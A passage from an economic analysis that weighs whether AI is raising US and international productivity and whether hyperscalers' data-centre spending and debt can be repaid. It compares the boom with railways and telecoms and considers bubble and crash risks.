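Hoarding also becomes a less likely explanation the longer the gains last. Productivity growth has been 1.1 percentage points above its earlier pace. For hoarding to produce all of that for three years, firms would have had to start with about 3% more labour than they could use. That is possible, but the required surplus grows with every further year of fast growth. By late 2026 it would be more than 4%, yet firms were complaining of labour shortages in 2021 and 2022.

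The most important limit is that the detailed industry figures Luck used end in 2024, before most firms had tried AI agents. He accepts that AI may be affecting individual firms and claims only to rule out effects large enough to change the productivity of whole industries by 2024. BLS has since published industry results for 2025 in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*, so economists can now repeat the test with another year of data.

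### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City bulletin, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) compared productivity growth across industries since late 2022. Growth was faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but a small set of industries accounted for most of the national gain, and AI adoption explained little of the change in each industry's contribution.

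Both findings can be true if the heaviest adopters are a small part of the economy. The link with adoption need not contradict Luck's results, because adoption and exposure are different. An industry may make little use of AI even if AI could help with much of its work.

*AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, suggests that industry averages may hide part of AI's effect. The researchers treated each industry in each state as a separate case, such as finance in Ohio or finance in Texas. They measured AI use in 2025 and early 2026 by asking workers how often they used it, and compared this with each case's economic record from 2016 to 2024. Their method controls for permanent differences between the cases and for anything that affected a whole industry in a given year.

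Output grew faster after 2020 where more workers used AI frequently. Employment also looked somewhat stronger, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. The pattern in output did not appear when the researchers used employers' reports of AI use, which were available only by industry.

Makridis and his colleagues call these results descriptive, not causal. They measured AI use after the growth it is supposed to explain, and the period of faster growth began two years before ChatGPT was released. Successful businesses may have had more money and more reason to try AI. The study is better evidence that broad industry data can miss things than that AI raised output.

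Carollo and colleagues also focus on timing in a Federal Reserve staff paper reviewing the evidence, which they mostly finished in June 2026. They conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth probably comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually, and think growth could rise further over the next several years as data centres open and workers learn to use the technology.

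The most reasonable reading of the American data seems to be that AI can't have started the pickup in productivity growth, which began before many people used AI, but may have helped keep growth high in 2025 and 2026. Finance executives' reports on revenue and staffing imply that AI raised output per worker by 0.6% in 2025. That is close to Furman's figure of half a percentage point, and too small to show up in industry data ending in 2024.

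### Evidence from Britain and Denmark

If AI is driving productivity, other countries should benefit too, since their firms can use the same models. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026*, a commentary for the Productivity Institute, that British output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Output rose 2.0% and hours fell 0.5%. Information and communication was among the industries that contributed most to growth in the quarter, and the *Financial Times* suggested that AI adoption might be part of the reason.

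However, the British figures depend heavily on how statisticians count hours. With the new official method, output per hour is 8.8% above its 2019 level, a gain of about 1.2% a year. With the older household survey, the gain is only 3.4%, or about 0.5% a year. This difference is larger than any plausible effect of AI so far. Output in other rich countries was much weaker in the same quarter. Italy and Japan recorded no growth, and the French economy shrank.

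Denmark offers better evidence because researchers there can link surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours. Imas reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. At firms that provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers said AI saved them more than an hour a day.

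The Danish study didn't measure output, so workers may have produced more in the same hours without earning more. About 8% of chatbot users said they had taken on new kinds of tasks, some of which involved checking AI's work. But the results suggest that AI was not yet allowing Danish employers to cut hours by 2024.

### Building AI and using it

Building AI also affects the national figures, through spending on data centres and sales by technology companies. This can happen even if AI doesn't benefit its users.

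In the late 1990s, more efficient production of computers and chips accounted for about a third of the American productivity surge. AI is unlikely to repeat this because most of the hardware is now made abroad, and gains in making it count toward the producing country's productivity.

American companies produce most of the leading AI models. In early 2026, Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics pointed out that output in the information and communication technology sector had risen while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was contributing substantially to productivity growth. Companies in this sector both sell AI and use it heavily, so their figures can't show how much other firms will gain.

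In his November article, Furman estimated the effect of the building boom alone. Spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of national output. He asked how different the economy would be if this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. To find out, he used FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996.

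By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending equalled 1.3% of output, but in the simulation it had raised output by only about 0.3%. Imports explain most of the difference. National output includes only what people produce inside the country, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million, and output rises by $25 million.

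Furman assumes that imports account for 75% of the extra spending, with shares of close to 90% for computers and about 10% for construction. That leaves a direct effect of about 0.33% of output (1.3% × 0.25). Based on trade data, the import share could be even higher, which would make the effect smaller.

The economy was also near full employment, so extra demand in one place partly displaced demand elsewhere. In the model, the Federal Reserve responds by raising interest rates, which discourages activities such as house-building. Actual investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%, though AI is not the only possible reason.

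Adding the rise in AI-related share prices doubles the effect to about 0.6% of output, because shareholders spend more when their shares gain value. Unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Higher employment would account for roughly half of the extra output, so output per worker would rise by about 0.3% at most. The building boom therefore can't explain much of the rise in productivity since 2019 either.

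These gains could disappear quickly. In the model, if data-centre spending returned to trend and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, without a recession. The simulation leaves out what the finished data centres help people produce, which will eventually matter far more than the money spent on building them if AI becomes very useful.

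### Telling the explanations apart

The two main explanations for the faster growth predict different things over the next few years.

| What to look for | If AI use is raising productivity | If firms were shedding surplus workers |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Rises above its usual pace | Stays near its usual pace |
| Labour productivity growth once hiring recovers | Stays above 2% a year | Falls back towards 1.5% or less |
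| Utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity | Picks up | Stays weak |
| Industries with the largest gains | Heavy users of AI, including many outside technology | Industries with the most surplus labour in 2021 |

The third quarter of 2026 fits the AI column better, because output grew at a 3.7% rate while hours hardly changed. But one quarter isn't enough evidence, and a stronger economy could produce the same figures for a while by keeping existing workers busier.

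Faster productivity growth in the industries that use AI most would be the most convincing evidence, because the other signs have too many possible causes. A firm that uses AI to cut staff would raise productivity by reducing hours, but so would a firm that sheds surplus workers it had been hoarding. Shedding hoarded workers would not explain faster productivity growth at law firms, insurers and other heavy users of AI in 2025 and 2026, unless they had more surplus workers than other firms. If their productivity doesn't grow faster even as they use AI more, the case for a national AI boom will be much weaker.

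In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget forecasts for Congress, included a boost from AI in its main productivity forecast for the first time. It estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly, federal deficits would rise by roughly $300 billion over ten years. CSIS calculates that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more if productivity growth lost all of the recent acceleration that came from slower growth in hours worked.

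## Whether AI revenue can pay for the data centres

Even if AI raises national productivity, the companies that build its data centres may not earn back what they spend. The table shows capital expenditure at the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle), from Wachter and Wachter (2026), *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*.

| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Compared with US output (%) |
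|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2 |
| 2026, forecast in the spring | 755 | 2.4 |
| 2027, estimate | 1,090 | 3.4 |

These are worldwide totals and include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. None of the five has published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts, leases and company statements. Plans for 2026 have grown since the spring. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by late October, five large technology companies expected to spend as much as $828 billion.

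### Spending more than they take in

Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure. A company that takes in $150 billion and spends $180 billion on data centres has a free cash flow of −$30 billion, which it must cover from savings, lenders or new shareholders. It can still report a large profit, because it spreads the cost of a server over several years in its accounts.

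Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history, now have negative free cash flow (Stanciuc (2026), *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Oracle's free cash flow turned negative first, and the company expects it to recover in 2028. Until then, Oracle wants suppliers to finance some of its projects and customers to pay in advance (IT之家 (2026), *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*, "AI infrastructure sets off an arms race"). Supplier loans also helped pay for the telecoms boom of the 1990s.

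The five hyperscalers have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started, some 30 years long, and $1.9 trillion is for equipment, energy and other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year ago, and Meta's is over $800 billion. The total includes some unrelated items, such as content for Alphabet and Amazon, but excludes existing leases and debt.

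Anthropic and OpenAI have made large commitments from a much smaller revenue base. Wachter and Wachter cite agreements for Anthropic to use 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity and OpenAI to use 2 gigawatts, starting to build up in 2027. In *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, Lorica (2026) discusses the growing computing commitments in Anthropic's share-offering documents under the title "Anthropic's $800 Billion Bet". If the commitments do total $800 billion, they equal about ten years of Anthropic's revenue at October's rate.

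AI borrowing grew quickly until the summer. In July, DSHR's Blog (2026) quoted an estimate by Torsten Slok of Apollo that AI accounted for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds. New AI debt worldwide then fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September (Parekh (2026), *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*). By mid-October, banks were pulling back (Mills (2026), *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*).

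### Debt that doesn't appear on Meta's balance sheet

Some of the borrowing is hard to see. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a finance professor at Columbia Business School, describes how Meta paid for Hyperion, a data centre that will cost about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the cost.

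Meta will rent Hyperion from 2029 under five successive four-year leases, and can leave when any of them ends. If it leaves, the property goes up for sale, and Meta must cover any shortfall below a guaranteed price. For example, if the guarantee were $20 billion and the property sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

Meta will have to pay either the later rent or the guarantee, but accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet for now. The venture pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. He thinks Meta accepts the extra interest because shareholders value it as a software company, and heavy debts would make it look more like a utility.

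Other hyperscalers have similar obligations. The rating agency Moody's counted $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on balance sheets.

### How AI compares with the railroads

Van Nieuwerburgh compares AI investment with earlier building booms as an average share of US national output.

| Boom | Years | Average investment (% of US output) |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–90 | 2.4 |
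| Electrification | 1905–25 | 1.1 |
| Interstate highways | 1956–73 | 1.6 |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8 |
| AI | 2025–32 | 2.8 (projected) |

The AI figure is based on announced plans. Developers have proposed as much as 200 gigawatts of new American data centres by 2032, four times what exists today. At $8.2 billion for each 200 megawatts, these would cost $8.2 trillion, or about 2.8% of output over eight years. Only 36 gigawatts were under construction when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote. If companies finished those and built nothing else, spending would average about 0.5% of output.

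Construction is also well behind the projection. The full 200 gigawatts would require about $275 billion of buildings a year, but American spending on data-centre buildings was running at $85 billion a year by the autumn, even after rising 73% in twelve months (Downing (2026), *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). Total spending is much closer to the projected share because companies are buying so much equipment, and by Furman's count it has already reached 2.5% of output. For the projection to hold, companies would have to keep total spending at roughly today's pace for years and put up buildings much faster.

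Averages also hide how high investment peaked. American railroad construction reached nearly 5% of output in the early 1870s, and British railway investment reached about 7% in 1847. AI would be the largest American boom in the table, but it has not reached those levels. The historical estimates are also rough. In a chart in Parekh's newsletter, railroad investment peaks at 2.2%, lower than Van Nieuwerburgh's average. AI is clearly larger than the telecoms boom, but its lead over the railroads depends on whose figures one uses.

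### What one data centre has to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh describes a typical AI site that draws 200 megawatts, as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes use. The building costs $2.2 billion, the power connections $0.4 billion, and the chips and other computing equipment $5.6 billion.

To work out how much revenue such a site needs, suppose that the building and power connections last 20 years and the owner wants a return of 10% a year. Suppose also that running the site costs $0.3 billion a year, of which electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour accounts for about $0.12 billion. The owner can then recover the cost of each asset through equal yearly payments, as a bank does with a mortgage:

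yearly payment = cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Here *r* is the required return and *n* is the life of the asset in years. If the computing equipment lasts four years, it must bring in $1.77 billion a year. The building and power connections must bring in another $0.31 billion a year. Including running costs, the site needs about $2.4 billion a year in revenue.

| Life of the chips and other equipment | Yearly payment for equipment ($ billion) | Revenue needed for a 10% return ($ billion) | Revenue needed for a 15% return ($ billion) |
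|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.25 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 4 years | 1.77 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 years | 1.48 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 years | 1.29 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

If the chips last three years instead of six, the site needs about 50% more revenue. The life of the building hardly matters, since doubling it to 40 years would save only about $40 million a year.

A chip can also lose most of its value while it still works, because newer chips do the same job more cheaply. If income from the equipment falls 20% a year over four years, the site needs to earn $2.9 billion in its first year, rather than the $2.4 billion it would need if that income stayed steady. A company that expects steady rents could therefore badly overestimate its income, even if none of its chips break.

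The hyperscalers' spending of $828 billion a year could build about 100 of these sites. Those sites would need about $240 billion in annual revenue, while the latest run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI total $131 billion. This comparison overstates the gap in one respect, since hyperscalers also rent computing to other customers and use it to sell their own advertising. But it leaves out everything they built before this year and will build after it.

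### Enough revenue for today's data centres

AI infrastructure revenue seems to cover the cost of the data centres that are already open. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026), an article for the newsletter Exponential View, estimates that this revenue is 143% of those data centres' yearly cost. Revenue would have to grow 64% a year to also cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

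If data centres cost $100 billion a year today, revenue is $143 billion. To cover their annual cost two years from now, revenue would have to grow 64% a year, multiplying by 2.7 to about $385 billion. At 40% a year, it would reach only $280 billion, or 73% of the cost. Amazon's cloud revenue has been growing at about 40% a year, while Google's has doubled in a year.

The 143% may also make demand look more secure than it is. AI companies are among the biggest renters of data centres, and OpenAI still makes large losses. Its investors are therefore paying part of its rent, and might stop. But the commitments aren't completely fixed, because companies can still cancel some chip orders before delivery.

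Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) separates payback from demand. AI has customers, but there may not be enough of them by the time the new data centres open.

### Inferring what companies expect

Wachter and Wachter assume that the hyperscalers' investment makes financial sense and calculate how much more productive AI must have become to justify it.

In their model, a company keeps adding capital until the last dollar invested earns just enough to cover depreciation and the required return. They assume AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year and investors require a 15% annual return, so the last dollar must earn 40 cents a year. If productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor *m*, the most profitable amount of capital rises by the same factor.

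The hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace the 25% of equipment that wore out, they had about $620 billion of capital. After a jump in productivity, they would replace a quarter of the old stock and expand it to *m* × $620 billion in the first year, then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. Total investment over the four years would be:

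$620 billion × (1.75*m* − 0.75)

Actual and expected investment for 2024–27 adds up to $2,452 billion, which implies that the hyperscalers are investing as if the AI sector had become about 2.7 times as productive. By the paper's estimate, this alone would add about 5 percentage points to growth in national output by 2030, far more than Acemoglu's forecast of 0.7% over ten years. The paper then allows for two further jumps in productivity, each with a 50% chance, a figure that represents great uncertainty and is not estimated from data. If both happen, the extra growth reaches 58 percentage points.

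The 2.7 figure depends heavily on the guess for 2027, which accounts for 44% of the investment. If spending stayed at $755 billion that year, the figure would be about 2.4. Across the five companies, it ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which is the smallest and the first to run out of free cash flow.

More importantly, the method measures what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, or that each may be building for customers that only one of them can win. If five companies each expect 40% of a market, they will build twice what it needs, even if all five are right about the technology. The same calculation for telecoms carriers in 1999 would have implied a large jump in productivity, but most of their investors lost money.

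### Where AI differs from earlier booms

| Boom | Demand when companies were building | Where most of the money came from | Life of the main assets | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Mostly forecast | Part-paid shares | Decades | Working railways |
| American railroads, 1870s | Mostly forecast | Bonds | Decades | Working railroads |
| Telecoms, 1990s | Growing, but wildly overestimated | Shares, bonds and supplier loans | Decades for fibre, years for equipment | Cheap fibre |
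| AI, 2026 | Enough for open sites, forecast for the rest | Company cash, with growing debt and leases | Years for chips, decades for buildings | Buildings and power connections, and chips for a few years |

The hyperscalers already have customers and large profits, which puts AI in a better position than most of its predecessors. A railway promoter in 1845 had no passengers, and most telecoms carriers had no profitable older business to support them. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the hyperscalers tend to pay for chips with their own cash and use outside debt for buildings. This is safer than the reverse, since buildings are more likely to outlast the loans. However, lenders have begun to accept chips as security too.

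AI does worse on the last two points. William Janeway, writing in FA Magazine (2025), points out that railway tracks and fibre stayed in place when the companies that had built them went bust. Fibre could lie unused for five years and then carry video, but a chip with a four-year life loses at least half its value if it sits idle for two. Buildings and power make up only about a third of the cost of an AI site, and even these may need expensive changes to suit later chips.

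A crash would still make computing cheap for a while, which would help start-ups and researchers. But they would have to use it soon.

### Three booms in four ended in a bust

AI is usually compared with only a few famous cases, such as railways and the internet. Gildea's study, which Warren and Gildea summarise, started with nearly 800 technologies from three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The cases include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s.

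Starting from a long list of technologies is much better than starting from famous successes, because the list can include inventions that came to little. It doesn't completely remove the selection problem, because booms that ended in a crash are easier to find than those that faded or grew steadily, as they leave more newspaper stories and court records. The proportion also depends on how large a rise counts as a boom and how large a fall counts as a bust.

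Gildea's 75% is a reasonable starting point for AI, but it should be adjusted for AI's particular circumstances. Warren and Gildea note that AI resembles past busts in two ways: investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and outsiders provide much of the money. They see the main difference as the revenue AI already earns. That seems right for now, though the difference will matter less if revenue doesn't keep up with the new data centres.

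### Is it a bubble?

Economists usually call an asset a bubble if its price is higher than its expected future income can justify. Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that bubbles are hard to identify because people disagree about future income. In May 2026, they judged that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas, such as private AI companies and speculative data-centre projects, but not in the largest chip and cloud companies.

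Part of their evidence against a general bubble is Nvidia's record quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. But much of that revenue is other companies' capital expenditure, and those companies will buy fewer chips if they can't earn enough from the ones they have. Revenue from people who use AI is better evidence, and it has grown very fast.

The main evidence for a bubble is that companies have committed money on the assumption that this growth will continue. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* (Storm) argues that the data-centre boom is a bubble and will be expensive for society when it pops. The boom could be a bubble even if the technology succeeds. Krugman (2025) describes an earlier boom in which enthusiasts were right that a technology would transform the economy, but shares in the companies behind it still lost most of their value.

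Investors changed their minds several times in the autumn of 2026. In October, worries about the cost of data centres helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, by $1 trillion. On 5 November the main index of American chip shares fell 12.25%, its worst day since March 2020, which left it more than a third below its June peak (Rastogi's *Dead Load* (2026)). Taiwan's stock market, which depends heavily on chips, had its largest ever fall in points (The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026)).

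Two weeks later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. Its shares opened 34% above the offer price, and the company ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Forlini.

Suppose Anthropic's shareholders eventually want yearly profits of $88 billion, which is 5% of that $1.76 trillion. If the company keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it will need about $290 billion in revenue a year, 3.6 times its October run rate. That is possible for a company whose quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but its growth has slowed, and it has not yet shown that it can keep close to 30% of its revenue as profit.

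Neither the falls nor the recovery settles the question. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon* describes research by Stolborg and Greenwood on media coverage of past bubbles. Journalists went back to calling the internet company Yahoo a bubble stock only in 2003, after the crash was over. Klement concludes that public worry about a bubble is a poor guide to when prices will fall. Wang and Chen also cite evidence that after a very sharp rise in an industry's shares, a crash is more likely, but average returns aren't necessarily lower.

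Borrowing costs might determine when a breaking point comes. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) quotes a market participant who could not tell whether rates had already reached that point or would have to rise another quarter or half a percentage point. In the calculation for a 200-megawatt site, adding half a point to the required return raises the revenue needed by only about $30 million a year, or just over 1%. Higher rates are therefore unlikely to make a good data centre unprofitable, but they are more dangerous for companies that must keep borrowing to finish projects they have started.

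### What a crash would do to everyone else

Columbia Business School quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers". This is probably an exaggeration, because so much of the equipment is imported. In Furman's simulation, an end to the boom slows growth but doesn't cause a recession.

That simulation covers lower spending and share prices, but not a wave of defaults. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, has warned that a joint fall in AI investment and share prices could do more damage than earlier booms suggest. New Left Review quotes its further warning that "hidden leverage may lead to credit market spillovers". Lease guarantees like Meta's are one form of hidden leverage.

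The risk depends largely on who would bear the losses. If they fell on the hyperscalers' shareholders, the result would look more like the dot-com crash, which caused a mild recession. Losses on data-centre debt would fall on banks, private lenders and pension funds, which might then cut credit to other businesses, as banks did in 1873. If an owner has borrowed 80% of a data centre's price, a 20% fall in its value would wipe out the owner's stake, and the lenders would bear any further loss.

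In *Why the bursting of the AI bubble*, Athanassakos expects governments to have less room to help than in earlier crashes, because US public debt is already expensive to service. Van Nieuwerburgh is less worried and thinks it is too early to call AI a danger to the whole financial system. However, he finds that shares in data-centre property companies, which used to move about half as much as the stock market, now move about as much as the market, so they offer investors less protection in a crash.

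The fall in lending since June might make a crash less damaging. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports a Wall Street veteran's argument that limits on financing are healthy and could make the boom last longer. If companies build more slowly, revenue has more time to catch up, and lenders have less to lose if it doesn't. But a company with a half-finished data centre and no way to borrow the money to complete it could fail before it earns anything, as Jay Cooke's bank did with the Northern Pacific.
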